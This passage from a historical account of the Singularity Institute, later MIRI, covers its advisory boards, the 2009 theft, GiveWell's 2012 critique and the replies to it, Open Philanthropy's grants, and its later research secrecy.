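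Little evidence of advice survives to contradict his account. The best is Bostrom's work with Yudkowsky. Around 2005 Yudkowsky wrote chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković and which appeared in 2008. Editors comment on drafts, so Bostrom, a professional philosopher, presumably criticised Yudkowsky's argument about AI. They later wrote "The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence", a 2014 handbook chapter that MIRI's *Our Team* mentions in Yudkowsky's biography. However, academics work together like this without an advisory board, and Bostrom might have done the same if he had never joined one. Goertzel certainly guided research at the institute, but as a member of staff.

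The institute was interested in expert opinion in these years. In August 2007 it began publishing interviews with people who worked on AI, cognitive science and existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster), and it expanded the series in March 2008. By February 2011 its staff were discussing a "Persistent Problems Group", which would assemble panels of experts on misunderstood topics. At the time, according to Muehlhauser, most of the institute's own advisers had never had a call from it. The most likely explanation is that nobody on the very small staff had the job of calling them.

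The institute could have used their help with management in particular. In the same 2012 discussion, Yudkowsky wrote that he had known he lacked the ability to run the organisation. Peterson had co-founded a non-profit in 1986, and Thiel had co-founded PayPal. Either could presumably have explained how to keep records, hire a manager or deal with donors, or recommended someone who could. Muehlhauser had no management experience either. He read what experts recommended, asked people who had already solved the same problem, and did what they told him.

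Some of the advisers may have accepted on the understanding that the institute would ask very little of them. Busy people can lend their names to a small charity to show support, and both sides may be content with that. The arrangement becomes misleading when donors take the list as evidence that the advisers have examined the charity's work.

### Reputation, audiences and donors

Advisers can help a charity's reputation without giving it advice. The 2011 Wikipedia article lists the four advisers and their credentials in its second paragraph, so readers learned of the links to Oxford and PayPal before reaching the institute's publications. Nobody appears to have studied whether the list persuaded people to donate.

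The advisers contributed more through their public appearances. At the first Singularity Summit, in May 2006, Kurzweil gave the keynote, Bostrom and Peterson were among the eleven other speakers, and Thiel moderated. According to Wikipedia, 1,300 people attended. The sponsors were Thiel, Kurzweil's website KurzweilAI.net, the institute and two Stanford centres. Four of the six known advisers took part, although Bostrom and Peterson may have joined the advisory board later. Their talks and sponsorship drew people to the event, rather than their title of adviser. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and the environmental writer Bill McKibben, who are not on the list of advisers, also spoke. If the institute had ever needed to rely on the IRS's facts-and-circumstances test, a conference talk would probably have helped it more than listing an adviser on its website.

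Foresight, Peterson's organisation, had given Yudkowsky an audience before the institute existed. In May 2000, two months before he co-founded the institute, he rushed out a version of his paper "Coding a Transhuman AI" in time for a Foresight gathering. He gave a talk called "Foundations of Order" at another in 2003. Through these meetings he reached people who already took speculative technology seriously, some of whom could afford to support it. Peterson may have helped to arrange the invitations, but Yudkowsky's connection with Foresight was older than the institute, so it cannot have depended on her becoming an adviser.

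Thiel is the only adviser known to have brought the institute a large sum. The money was his own, though he also attracted other donations by promising to match them. His matching drive had been running for nearly eight weeks when he joined the board, so the appointment looks like recognition for a gift he was already making. The *Timeline* describes him as advising on strategy and helping to secure long-term funding, but the news page it cites is the source for his appointment, and the description of his duties may be the compiler's guess.

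### A donor on the advisory board

Having a major donor as an adviser has some advantages, because he has a financial reason to ask how the work is going and the staff are sure to answer him. Thiel also knew far more than Yudkowsky about building an organisation.

The staff cannot weigh a donor's advice as freely as anyone else's. If Bostrom had told Yudkowsky to drop a project, Yudkowsky could have disagreed and carried on. With Thiel, who was a donor, he would have had to wonder whether the next gift depended on his answer, even if Thiel had not intended a threat. Nothing suggests that Thiel used his position to put pressure on the staff.

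Thiel had influence without a director's legal duties. A donor who only advises can press for a change that serves his own interests, and if the directors accept it, only they are legally responsible.

Readers of the advisory board list could also count Thiel's support twice, by treating his name on the list and his large gift as independent endorsements when both reflected one man's judgment. A charity can prevent this by noting on the list which advisers are donors. Thiel's matching drive was public, so an attentive reader could have made the connection.

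### Oversight

The advisers had no power to oversee the institute, and there is no sign that they oversaw it informally. Reinhart, an outsider, explained the error in the 2005 balance, and an intern discovered a theft from the institute in 2009.

An adviser's one sanction is to resign and explain why. For a small charity that relies on a few famous names, a public resignation by Bostrom or Thiel would have been damaging. But an adviser can't resign over a problem he doesn't know about, and if the charity never contacts him, he will probably learn of it when everyone else does.

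### The Foresight Institute

The Singularity Institute's choice of advisers followed an established practice among futurist charities. Christine Peterson and Eric Drexler founded the Foresight Institute in 1986, according to Foresight Institute's *About*. Drexler worked on molecular nanotechnology, the idea of building machines and materials molecule by molecule. Like the Singularity Institute, Foresight is a 501(c)(3) organisation concerned with a technology that does not yet exist. It also had early help from a rich technologist, the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, whose money it used to set up two smaller organisations in 1991.

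The *Foresight Institute* entry in SourceWatch, a wiki about advocacy groups, lists thirteen members of Foresight's board of advisors as of July 2013. They included the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, the energy analyst Amory Lovins, the computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart, and Kurzweil. A separate editorial advisory board had six members, including de Grey. Kurzweil, de Grey and Peterson, half of the Singularity Institute's six known advisers, thus also had roles at Foresight. They could easily pass news and contacts between the two organisations, but both organisations were partly drawing on the reputations of the same people.

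Foresight has left somewhat more evidence of what its advisers did. John Gilmore of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online, joined the board together with Kurzweil. According to Foresight Institute's *Kurzweil, Gilmore join Foresight Board of Advisors*, Gilmore said he was talking with the staff about business models that do not limit people's right to make copies, and about the conflict between strict intellectual property and freedom of inquiry. He added that Foresight had been advising him for more than a decade. Kurzweil's statement was much more general. Peter Diamandis of the X Prize Foundation, another of the advisers in 2013, had been chosen in 2004 to chair the committee for Foresight's $250,000 Feynman Grand Prize, where his experience of running prizes would clearly have been useful.

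The well-known names had less effect on specialists. In letters published in 2003, the chemist and Nobel laureate Richard Smalley argued that the molecular assemblers Drexler proposed were physically impossible. Drexler replied, but federal money for nanotechnology went largely to materials science and nanoscale devices rather than his programme. Steven Block, a biophysicist at Stanford, thought that the futurists around Foresight owed too much to science fiction and that the field had to escape the "giggle factor" to be taken seriously. The 2013 list has computer scientists, a lawyer and several futurists but no academic chemist. Such a board can impress the public, but it is unlikely to persuade chemists, who can assess the chemistry themselves. The Singularity Institute's board had the same weakness with AI researchers.

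### The Lifeboat Foundation

The Lifeboat Foundation, a non-profit concerned with existential risks from biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI, made its advisory boards very large. It says that most advisory boards are "too small to do more than provide some advice", while its own members develop programmes and write reports, books and proposals.

A large board can cover many subjects, and a few energetic members may do useful work even if the rest do nothing. For example, Michael Vassar wrote Lifeboat's Nanoshield proposal with the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas. But such examples don't show how many members contributed, and staying in touch with a very large board would take a lot of staff time. If a charity had 1,000 advisers, spending one hour a year with each would take an employee 25 weeks of full-time work.

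A long list of advisers helps to recruit more. In March 2006 a science fiction novelist announced on his website, in *Scientific Advisory Board* (2006), that he was joining the Lifeboat Foundation's scientific advisers. He named Kurzweil, the writers David Brin and Gregory Benford, and two Nobel laureates, the physicist Frank Wilczek and the economist Clive Granger. These fellow advisers were evidently part of the attraction. His announcement also publicised the foundation to his readers, at no cost to Lifeboat.

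Lifeboat also used its members' reputations in its publicity. In February 2009, before Singularity University opened, a notice in Lifeboat Foundation's *Press Releases* (2009) reported that Google and NASA were backing the school and called its future head "the Lifeboat Foundation's Ray Kurzweil". The notice said he had donated "over five figures", worked on the BioShield programme and on a report for the businessman Richard Branson, and helped draft the foundation's mission statement. If this is accurate, Kurzweil did more for Lifeboat than lend his name, but the source is the foundation's own publicity. As with Thiel, the adviser with the most recorded involvement was also a donor.

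Kurzweil advised several such groups besides the Singularity Institute, including Foresight and Lifeboat. SourceWatch's *Ray Kurzweil* lists him as a former adviser to the Extropy Institute, a transhumanist organisation, and as a scientific adviser to the Maximum Life Foundation. He is at least as likely to have advised all five because he supported the whole movement and agreed when asked as because each group met high standards.

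Many people in early AI safety passed through the Lifeboat Foundation's boards. The foundation's *Advisory Board* page has a biography of Goertzel from his time as the Singularity Institute's director of research. Other members included Jaan Tallinn and the cosmologist Anthony Aguirre, who both later co-founded the Future of Life Institute. According to his biography elsewhere on the foundation's site, Vassar supported the Singularity Institute's main idea, its proposal for Friendly AI, but had doubts about how realistic it was. Despite these doubts, he became the institute's president in 2009 and joined its board of directors, where he had a vote.

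### Advisers after 2012

Before it changed its name in January 2013, the institute also sought advice from volunteers. *Please advise the Singularity Institute with your domain* invited experts to take occasional questions from staff or have short conversations with them. Volunteers who did not know an answer could suggest where to look. The institute wanted people from most branches of economics, mathematics, computer science, physics and biology. It also asked for help with American and Californian law, tax compliance, non-profit development and marketing, which most of its famous advisers did not specialise in.

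By May 2013 the institute, now called MIRI, had "a few dozen volunteer advisors" and wanted more (MIRI, 2013). Muehlhauser wrote in the appeal that the staff would send them questions and early drafts. Often the staff would not want technical advice, only experts' reactions to MIRI's writing, including its tone. MIRI most needed mathematical logicians, which matched its turn from conferences to research. The volunteers had no more power than the earlier advisers, but they had offered to answer questions, and the staff had told them what to expect.

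MIRI also consulted experts publicly, publishing 19 conversations with outside specialists in 2013 and 56 in 2014. It gave the series a lower priority in mid-2014 because the returns were diminishing. Unlike a list of advisers, the conversations let readers see what each expert thought, including any disagreement with the institute.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, was one of the institute's research advisers, according to his biography on the Lifeboat Foundation site. Research associates, such as Mihály Barasz in 2012, had closer ties to the institute because they worked on its own research problems. These advisers and associates took over much of the technical work that an advisory board might have done, but they did not fully replace one, as MIRI continued to display a short list of prominent advisers.

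A December 2024 copy of the team page names four "Spotlighted Advisors": Stuart Russell, a professor at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook; Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute; Steve Omohundro, president of Self-Aware Systems; and Peterson. Three of the four were AI researchers, unlike the futurists and investors on the earlier board. Russell in particular had a standing in computer science that the earlier advisers lacked. Only Peterson was also on the 2011 list of four.

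The page was not a reliable guide to who was active at MIRI. It still listed the mathematician Scott Garrabrant among the full-time research staff, although he had left in June 2024. Some of the listings for advisers may also have been out of date.

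## The 2009 theft and GiveWell's 2012 review

In 2009 the Singularity Institute lost $118,803 to theft, or 22% of its budget for the year. The budget figure, $541,080, comes from Holden Karnofsky, who co-directed GiveWell, an American organisation that researches charities for donors. An intern discovered the loss.

On its 2009 return, the institute blamed the loss on a contractor who had misappropriated its assets. Luke Muehlhauser, by then executive director, answered Karnofsky's criticism in July 2012 with *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, where he wrote instead that "two former employees" had stolen the money. One of the two may have been a contractor, since a commenter familiar with the institute's affairs wrote in 2011 that only one contractor had the necessary access to the accounts. The institute may also have learned the extent of the theft gradually, because an early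 police report put the loss at $51,000, less than half the final figure.

In December 2009, Michael Vassar, then president, emailed supporters about the theft. According to one recipient, he said that the institute had trusted someone who took advantage of it, that legal action limited what he could say, and that people could write to him with questions. The return added little except the amount and the institute's lawsuit to recover it. In 2011, readers of the accounts were still asking how anyone could have taken so much from such a small organisation.

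The directors had discussed whether to report the theft, expecting that donors would hold it against them. One participant later gave three reasons for reporting it: the directors didn't want a secret that somebody else could expose, they thought they owed donors honesty, and the participant had read that people who embezzle from charities often move through several before one reports them. Muehlhauser knew of another charity that had lost more and told nobody. The directors had limited choice about disclosure, because the theft was plainly large enough to count as a "significant diversion" on the full Form 990, and an honest return would have revealed it within a year or two. They did choose to tell supporters and the police much sooner.

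Early in 2012 the institute won stipulated judgments (court judgments on terms both sides accept) against the two people for the full amounts. By July it had recovered several thousand dollars, less than a tenth of the loss.

### The missing controls

A small charity can guard against theft by having one person make the payments, another check the bank statements against the books, and a director or outside accountant review the results. The institute had several bank accounts and too few people watching them. In a comment under Karnofsky's review, Muehlhauser listed expense tracking, monitoring of funds and proper bookkeeping among the things the institute had neglected for 11 years, though it began some monitoring after the theft.

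Amy Willey joined the staff in December 2009, the month of Vassar's email, and took on much of the repair work. The institute consolidated its accounts to leave fewer to watch. By 2012, Muehlhauser wrote, at least three staff members checked them regularly, as did a treasurer who was neither an employee nor a director. By 2014, however, the treasurer, Kevin Fischer, was a director. One reader suggested also requiring two people to approve any large payment, with $5,000 or $10,000 as possible thresholds. Such a rule could prevent a theft that regular checks would find only after the money had gone.

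By July 2012 the institute still had no independent audit. A reader reported that a friend studying accounting would never give to a charity without one. Muehlhauser replied that an outside accountant already prepared the tax returns, but that the institute first had to hire a bookkeeper and put its records in order. He was interviewing bookkeepers. He hoped to find a firm that would do the audit for free, a task he placed "somewhere around #27" on his urgent list, and offered to reserve any donations earmarked for an audit. California required an audit only when a charity's donations reached $2 million a year, and the institute's total revenue in 2012 was $1.63 million.

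MIRI publishes accountants' reviews for 2012 to 2015 and auditors' reports for 2016 to 2024. The first published audit therefore covers a year seven years after the theft. In a review, an accountant questions the managers and looks for figures that do not make sense. An auditor also tests the records against outside evidence, such as bank confirmations, and gives an opinion on whether the accounts are fair. Neither is certain to expose a theft, but a charity preparing for either has to reconcile its books with its bank balances.

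### GiveWell's questions in 2011

GiveWell had concentrated on fields such as international aid, where a charity can often point to evidence that its programme works. Supporters of the Singularity Institute kept asking for its opinion of the institute, and GiveWell (2010) gave a short one in a post that June. The writer called the risks and benefits of AI enormous and regretted that many people laughed at the subject, but did not consider the institute a strong opportunity for donors. The writer planned to attend that year's Singularity Summit to learn more.

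In February 2011 Karnofsky interviewed Jasen Murray, who ran the institute's programme for visiting fellows, and some of his colleagues. They estimated the institute's spending at about $500,000 a year. Yudkowsky earned about $80,000, Vassar $60,000, Willey $50,000 and the researcher Anna Salamon $36,000. The fellows received room and board, and some also received $1,500 a month. Their programme cost about $15,000 a month. Together, the four salaries and a full year of the programme would come to $406,000, or about four-fifths of the total.

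The institute's return for 2010 shows spending of $644,669, well above the staff's estimate. The staff probably left out the Summit, which they said slightly more than paid for itself. If the Summit cost about as much as the $158,891 it brought in, the remaining spending was about $486,000, close to what they told Karnofsky. They put income over the previous year at $500,000 to $700,000, including $250,000 from Peter Thiel, which would be 36% to 50% of the total.

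Karnofsky asked whether much more money would let the institute do much more. The staff said they had no immediate plans for additional funding, although a team to build a Friendly AI might one day cost several million dollars a year. He concluded that the institute was not yet asking GiveWell to find it new donors. The remaining question was whether its existing donors should keep giving (a "hold", in stockbrokers' terms) or stop (a "sell").

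Karnofsky accepted the institute's claim that an unfriendly AI could threaten human survival, but he doubted that its team could do anything about it. He knew too little about AI research to judge the work himself, so he looked for signs that outsiders could check, such as patents, publications and commercially useful inventions. The staff said they were trying to publish in academic journals. They were more cautious about inventions, because general advances in AI might help someone else build a dangerous system first. Karnofsky suggested harmless products, such as software for translation or speech recognition, which would earn money and test whether the researchers had the unusual insight they claimed. Building such a product would have taken a very small staff away from the problem they wanted to solve.

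That December, a donor cited the interview in a discussion of the institute's end-of-year appeal and thought it a bad sign that the staff had not known what to do with new money. The reply in *Singularity Institute $100,000 end-of-year fundraiser only 20% filled so far* (2011) said that Murray's answers "were problematic" and misrepresented the institute's positions, and it pointed to a strategic plan that the institute had published since. But Murray was not speaking alone, and both he and Willey had been able to correct Karnofsky's notes before publication. The simplest explanation is that the institute had no agreed plan for expansion in February 2011 and wrote one later that year.

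### A donor's reasons

The staff had named Thiel and Jaan Tallinn as their two most impressive supporters. Karnofsky did not know about Tallinn and said a conversation with him might change his mind. Karnofsky and Tallinn spoke by telephone in May 2011, exchanged emails until late June, and published the result (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, also took part in the call.

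Tallinn put the probability of people dying in an AI disaster in double digits. He compared the situation to a terminal disease, where a patient tries whatever might help even if the timing is poor. He therefore saw no reason to demand saleable by-products, just as a patient wouldn't insist that a cure have some other use. He knew of two to five safety research groups, depending on how one counted, and thought the world needed many more.

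Tallinn's evidence about the institute itself was weaker. He said his knowledge of its research output was limited and its main achievement was drawing attention to the problem. As an experienced programmer, he vouched for the staff as very intelligent and immersed in the right questions. He also quoted Moshe Looks, an AI developer at Google, who had urged others in the field to listen to Yudkowsky. Tallinn wanted the institute to develop practical safety tools, such as hidden mechanisms to shut down a misbehaving AI. But when Karnofsky asked about the team's capabilities, Tallinn remarked that it seemed to have enough funding for its current work.

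Amodei objected that nobody understood the danger well enough to know which precautions would help, and that some might make things worse. Karnofsky added that future researchers would have far better tools, so most of what the institute learned now would be obsolete before anyone needed it. Tallinn replied that this was possible but far from certain, and that waiting was reckless with so much at stake. By the end, each side could state what the other believed, and they attributed most of their disagreement to different estimates of how AI would develop.

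If Tallinn's estimate of the danger was right, he had good reasons to fund somebody, though weaker reasons to choose this particular organisation. Very few others existed. A donor who thinks this way is unlikely to stop giving because of poor bookkeeping, since the alternative may be to fund nothing.

### Karnofsky's case against donating

By 2012 GiveWell had opened a programme called GiveWell Labs, which could consider a charity in any field. That May, Karnofsky posted "Thoughts on the Singularity Institute" on Less Wrong. GiveWell endorsed the decision not to recommend the institute, but the detailed arguments were his own. He used only public information. Muehlhauser, Amodei and Cari Tuna were among those who read a draft. Tuna and her husband, Dustin Moskovitz, later became Open Philanthropy's main funders.

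In the technical part of the post, Karnofsky argued that even a carefully designed Friendly AI would probably end in disaster, and that the institute had neglected a safer kind of AI, a "tool" that reports its conclusions to people and takes no action itself. He also thought the institute's picture of the future was so specific that its theories would most likely prove irrelevant.

The rest of the review concerned whether the organisation deserved money even from someone who shared its fears. Karnofsky found no achievement showing that the staff were suited to such an ambitious task. They published little for their number and spent much of their time on blog posts, training in rationality and, in Yudkowsky's case, popular books. He welcomed the institute's new strategic plan and monthly updates, but they contained few goals for judging whether it was succeeding. He thought that charities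 often fail because they lack the feedback businesses get from customers, and that the institute had passed up chances to create such feedback.

Karnofsky expected that such important claims would have attracted strong endorsements if the institute had argued them well. Supporters had mentioned Thiel and Ray Kurzweil, but Karnofsky had found no public statement by either man agreeing with its specific views, and after watching them speak at the Summit he suspected that they did not agree. Thiel seemed to favour faster innovation in general, and Kurzweil looked to transparency and strong institutions for safety. A clear endorsement of the institute's arguments from either man would have changed Karnofsky's view somewhat. Looking for endorsements is a sensible way for a non-specialist to judge a technical organisation, though it puts any group working on a new subject at a disadvantage, because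 few experts have studied the subject yet.

The staff's apparent belief that they were unusually rational also troubled Karnofsky. He thought the best evidence of this would be success at something difficult, and they had little to show. Such confidence could lead them to dismiss critics as less rational and to hire people who already agreed with them. He saw the theft as another sign of poor management. A loss that large relative to the budget indicated a major failure in either hiring or financial controls, and he had seen no satisfactory public account of what happened.

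Some supporters told Karnofsky that none of this mattered, because even a tiny chance of preventing human extinction would justify a gift. He considered this a form of "Pascal's mugging", a thought experiment in which a stranger demands money and promises an astronomical reward. However unlikely the promise, the stranger can always make the reward large enough for the expected value to favour paying. Anyone who accepts this reasoning could be persuaded to fund almost anything, and a badly run charity that claims huge stakes would have no need to improve. Karnofsky pointed out that Vassar and Yudkowsky also rejected the argument. They believed the chance of success was substantial, so they still had to show that the institute was competent.

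He concluded that withholding money from the institute would probably do more for its mission than giving it, although he thought the institute should have some funding. Donors committed to reducing extinction risks could use a donor-advised fund, an account held by a charity from which the donor recommends grants later. The money would then be available for a better organisation, and the institute would have a reason to improve. To be fair to the institute, he promised to read up to 50,000 words of reply if its executive director or a majority of its board authorised them.

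### The institute's replies

After reading the draft, Muehlhauser agreed that the complaints were generally either correct, especially those about past competence, or mistaken but not yet clearly answered in print. Karnofsky counted this admission in the institute's favour. Muehlhauser later authorised three replies, two by himself and one by Yudkowsky on tool AI, which together used 13,940 of the 50,000 words.

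In his full reply, Muehlhauser accepted that the institute lacked impressive endorsements and said it had not tried very hard to get them. He thought its best endorsement was in the standard AI textbook co-written by Stuart Russell, which had several pages on the risks of AI and discussed Yudkowsky's work. He admitted that the staff had often overestimated their rationality and that the institute's leaders had been "pretty irrational about organizational development". But he rejected worldly success as a test of rationality, since success also depends on money, intelligence and the ability to work hard.

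He defended the institute's popular writing and conferences as a necessary first stage. A research team would need at least a few million dollars a year and a supply of very able mathematicians, and he thought the institute could find neither until more people cared about the subject. He also thought reforming the institute would be easier than replacing it, because it already had donors, staff and experience with a cause that resembled science fiction. He acknowledged that a new organisation would start without the institute's bad reputation.

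Most of the reforms Muehlhauser could point to had begun before Karnofsky's post. He explained in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director* that, as an intern in 2011, he had spent more than a hundred hours with the staff preparing the institute's first strategic plan, which the board then ratified. The institute had also set up a donor database, started logging staff work, brought its staff together and improved its bookkeeping. Louie Helm joined as director of development in September 2011 and Muehlhauser became executive director two months later. Karnofsky had a good impression of both and expected some improvement.

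Yudkowsky, a founder who sat on the institute's board, first commented that the improvements had required more money than the institute had in earlier years. Muehlhauser publicly disagreed. He wrote that many of the reforms had cost very little, and that others had cost less than things the institute had already paid for, such as Ben Goertzel's AI research or flats in Berkeley for visiting fellows. He said most of the changes came straight from *Nonprofit Kit for Dummies*, and that "a gap in general rationality" had stopped his predecessors from making them. Yudkowsky then explained that he had not meant to blame everything on a lack of money. He said the people he had hoped would run the institute in his place had not succeeded. Funding had kept it alive until it found Muehlhauser, and had let it pay him for a while before anyone knew he would become executive director.

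Other commenters' accounts had little to do with money. One who had offered to help run the institute recalled being told they were "too competent" for that and should start another business. The same commenter said the institute scored its visiting fellows on an internal points system that gave no credit for improving the organisation. A more sympathetic commenter had watched Wikimedia's charities and an Australian music association take years to make equally basic changes, and thought the institute's slowness was normal.

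Yudkowsky's explanation makes sense for the search for a manager, which takes time and wages, but it is a weaker excuse for the missing controls. A second person can check a bank statement in about an hour a month, and a year of Willey's 2011 salary was less than half of what the institute lost in the theft.

In his response to the replies, Karnofsky argued that a charity with a broad aim has to meet a higher standard than one with a narrow task. Donors can check whether a group has produced a particular piece of theory, but if it promises to reduce AI risk by whatever means seem best, they have to trust its judgement. Karnofsky had enjoyed the institute's popular writing and the Summit, which Muehlhauser had offered as achievements, but did not think they justified that much trust. He also compared the institute with every charity seeking donations, not just the few that worked on AI.

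Another reader, Wei Dai, asked what an organisation would have to achieve to pass Karnofsky's test, and how likely such an organisation was to appear within five or ten years if the institute's donors put their money into a fund. This was a serious problem for Karnofsky's advice, because if no better group appeared, the money would sit idle while the only dedicated group shrank. On a smaller point, Muehlhauser had warned that the charity holding a donor-advised fund could ignore the donor's wishes, but after looking into the large providers Karnofsky named, he agreed that this was unlikely.

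### Who held the institute to account

Only the directors had the legal power to correct these problems. They reported the theft, tried to recover the money and appointed a young researcher who was willing to criticise them in public. One commenter thought hardly any other organisation would have appointed such a person. But for nine years the directors had not insisted on basic controls, and by 2011 two of the five were running the institute they supervised. Most of the advisers told Muehlhauser that the institute had never asked for their advice.

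The IRS examined the institute's 2010 tax year. Yudkowsky wrote in July 2012 that the institute had recently passed, but Muehlhauser corrected him, saying the examination was still going on. The result would not show how much the institute had achieved, since an honest organisation can obey all the tax rules and still achieve very little.

Large donors could have forced changes by making them a condition of their gifts. Some sat on the board and may have pressed for reform there, but the gifts continued. Thiel's $250,000 came after Vassar had emailed supporters about the theft, and Tallinn and Edwin Evans offered their matching funds a year after that email. Smaller donors did not visibly turn away after Karnofsky's review either. Contributions rose 51% in 2012, although they might have risen further without the review. Two readers of Muehlhauser's July reply promptly gave $3,000 and $1,100.

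Muehlhauser was not sure that such candour helped the institute. He wondered whether people give mainly out of warm feeling, in which case every detailed statement gives them something new to dislike. One supporter thought less of the institute after reading Yudkowsky's reply on tool AI. Others said its earlier silence had annoyed them and they found the explanations encouraging. If Muehlhauser's suspicion was right, a charity that depends on donations has a financial reason to tell its donors less, which makes it harder for them to supervise it.

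Outside critics examined the institute most thoroughly. Brandon Reinhart went through its tax returns unpaid, and Karnofsky questioned its staff and supporters for more than a year before writing his review. They made its leaders answer in public but could not compel them to act. Junior people inside the institute had more direct effect, since one intern found the theft and another wrote the strategic plan and later took charge. Karnofsky gained real leverage only after he changed his mind about the cause and after Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell, became one of MIRI's largest donors.

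## MIRI since 2013: foundation grants and cryptocurrency gifts

The Singularity Institute sold its name along with its conference and became MIRI in January 2013. It also rewrote its charitable purpose, which was still worded the same way on MIRI's 2024 return: to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence "has a positive impact". MIRI may do this by conducting research, raising awareness, advising people around the world and, "as necessary", building such an intelligence itself "with humane, stable goals".

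Building an AI was the institute's whole purpose in 2000, but by 2013 it was the last of several listed purposes, and MIRI would do it only if it had to. The other purposes are so broad that the directors have since changed most of what MIRI does without rewording them. Until about 2022 its main work, according to MIRI (2025), was technical research on how to build such systems safely. It now tries to persuade the world not to build them. Donors who had given general support had no legal say in this change, though they could decline to give again.

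Without a conference to run, MIRI spent $702,093 in 2013, about half as much as the year before. Luke Muehlhauser remained executive director until 2015, when he left to work for GiveWell and Nate Soares succeeded him. Individual supporters still provided much of the money. A summer drive announced by Soares (2015) raised $631,957 from 263 donors, or 40% of that year's contributions. In the 2016 drive, 251 donors gave $589,248 towards a goal of $750,000, and MIRI made up the shortfall from gifts in November and December. These donors could support a small research group, but not the much larger one Soares wanted.

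### Karnofsky's change of mind

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, made its first grant to MIRI in 2016. Its co-founders, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, have given away more than $5 billion through their own foundation, Good Ventures, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. Good Ventures has no staff, so the couple rely heavily on Coefficient Giving's advice. Open Philanthropy's executive director in 2016 was Holden Karnofsky, who had advised donors in 2012 not to give money to MIRI.

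Karnofsky explained his reasoning that September in the essay *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*. One issue was the importance of the risks from advanced AI. He had assumed that AI researchers had good reasons for ignoring the subject, but after talking to a number of them, he concluded that most had not studied it and that no established academic field had the relevant expertise. He therefore saw their indifference as weak evidence that the danger was small. He had also come to think better of the people and ideas of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time, and he now put less weight on whether a project had measurable results to learn from.

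The last point withdrew part of his case against the Singularity Institute, which he had faulted for avoiding feedback. The first greatly weakened another complaint, that it lacked endorsements from experts, since he no longer believed that the right experts existed. But he had changed his mind mostly about the cause. In its published account of its 2016 grant, Open Philanthropy still expressed strong reservations about MIRI's research.

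### How Open Philanthropy decided the amounts

Open Philanthropy asked its technical advisers and several outside academics to read MIRI's recent papers. It summed up the advisers' view by comparing the work to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years, a harsh judgement of an organisation that had spent $1.65 million in 2015. The advisers also doubted that solving MIRI's chosen problems would do much to reduce the danger from AI.

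Open Philanthropy nevertheless gave MIRI $500,000 for one year of general support, because very few groups were working on the problem, MIRI's approach differed from everyone else's, and the institute had helped bring attention and people to the field. Open Philanthropy would have considered a much larger sum if the papers had impressed it. The grant equalled 22% of MIRI's contributions in 2016, large enough to matter to MIRI but small enough that Open Philanthropy could stop funding it without forcing it to close.

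The next grant, in 2017, was $3.75 million over three years. Open Philanthropy had received a very favourable review of one MIRI paper, on "logical induction", a method of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. It described the unnamed reviewer as an outstanding machine learning researcher with an interest in AI safety. Open Philanthropy's advisers remained sceptical on balance, but the review persuaded it that MIRI's work had a real chance of proving extremely valuable. That was enough because Open Philanthropy was willing to back many projects that would probably fail. By then it had also made other grants in AI safety, and worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like an endorsement of MIRI's approach over others.

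One anonymous opinion is weak justification for increasing a grant to two and a half times its previous size. Outsiders could not check the reviewer's standing or ask whether a second expert agreed, though they could read the paper, which MIRI had published.

MIRI also announced that Open Philanthropy might increase its support later, as long as it supplied no more than half of MIRI's funding. Such a limit encourages a charity to keep looking for other donors. It also lets those donors influence how much Open Philanthropy gives, because each extra dollar from them allows it to give another. A separate grant of $150,000 paid for an AI safety retraining project. According to Open Philanthropy's description, as copied in Longterm Wiki's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, MIRI planned to use the grant for stipends and guidance so that programmers could spend three to six months moving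 into the field.

Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI two grants, each over two years: $2.1125 million in 2019 and $7.7 million in 2020. About $1.5 million of the 2020 grant came from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, who gave through a partnership with Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy based both amounts on recommendations from its Committee for Effective Altruism Support, a group of people familiar with the organisations it was considering.

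The four main grants total $14.07 million. EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* gives a total of over $14.7 million by July 2022. The retraining grant accounts for part of the difference, and a later increase to the 2019 award probably explains the rest. If MIRI recorded all of this money between 2016 and 2021, Open Philanthropy supplied about 47% of its contributions in those years, excluding the two very large cryptocurrency gifts of 2021, which is very close to the limit of one half.

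### Research that MIRI kept private

Between the second and third of these grants, MIRI stopped publishing most of its new work. In November 2018 Soares announced that the institute would keep results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them. He feared that some results might help other people build more powerful AI before anyone knew how to make it safe. He also wanted researchers to be able to pursue ideas without first working out whether they could safely publish them.

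The policy made the expert reviews of 2016 and 2017 hard to repeat. Referees cannot assess unpublished papers without access to them, and a confidential review would have required MIRI to show its most sensitive ideas to an outsider, with MIRI choosing which results that person saw. The committee could consider the researchers' past work, their reputation among people who knew them, and the general case for the approach. These are reasonable grounds for hiring someone for a long project, but the committee could not tell from them whether the project was going well.

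Donors without such contacts had even less information. During MIRI's 2025 appeal, a prospective donor asked for a list of what MIRI had produced over several years and how much it had cost. They accepted that secrecy might be reasonable when MIRI was approaching a few large private donors, but thought it was a poor basis for raising substantial sums from the public.

In December 2020, about eight months after Open Philanthropy's largest grant to MIRI, Soares reported that the research programme MIRI had begun in 2017 had largely failed, and that he and Eliezer Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. MIRI spent $17.4 million from 2018 to 2020, though not all of it on this programme. Outsiders had no good way to foresee the failure, and learned of it because the people responsible chose to disclose it.

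MIRI's secrecy also revived an earlier problem with the rules on what a scientific charity may withhold. MIRI continued to publish some work and could also claim to be educational, so it was probably in little danger of losing its exemption. There is no sign that the IRS ever raised the matter.

### Gifts of cryptocurrency

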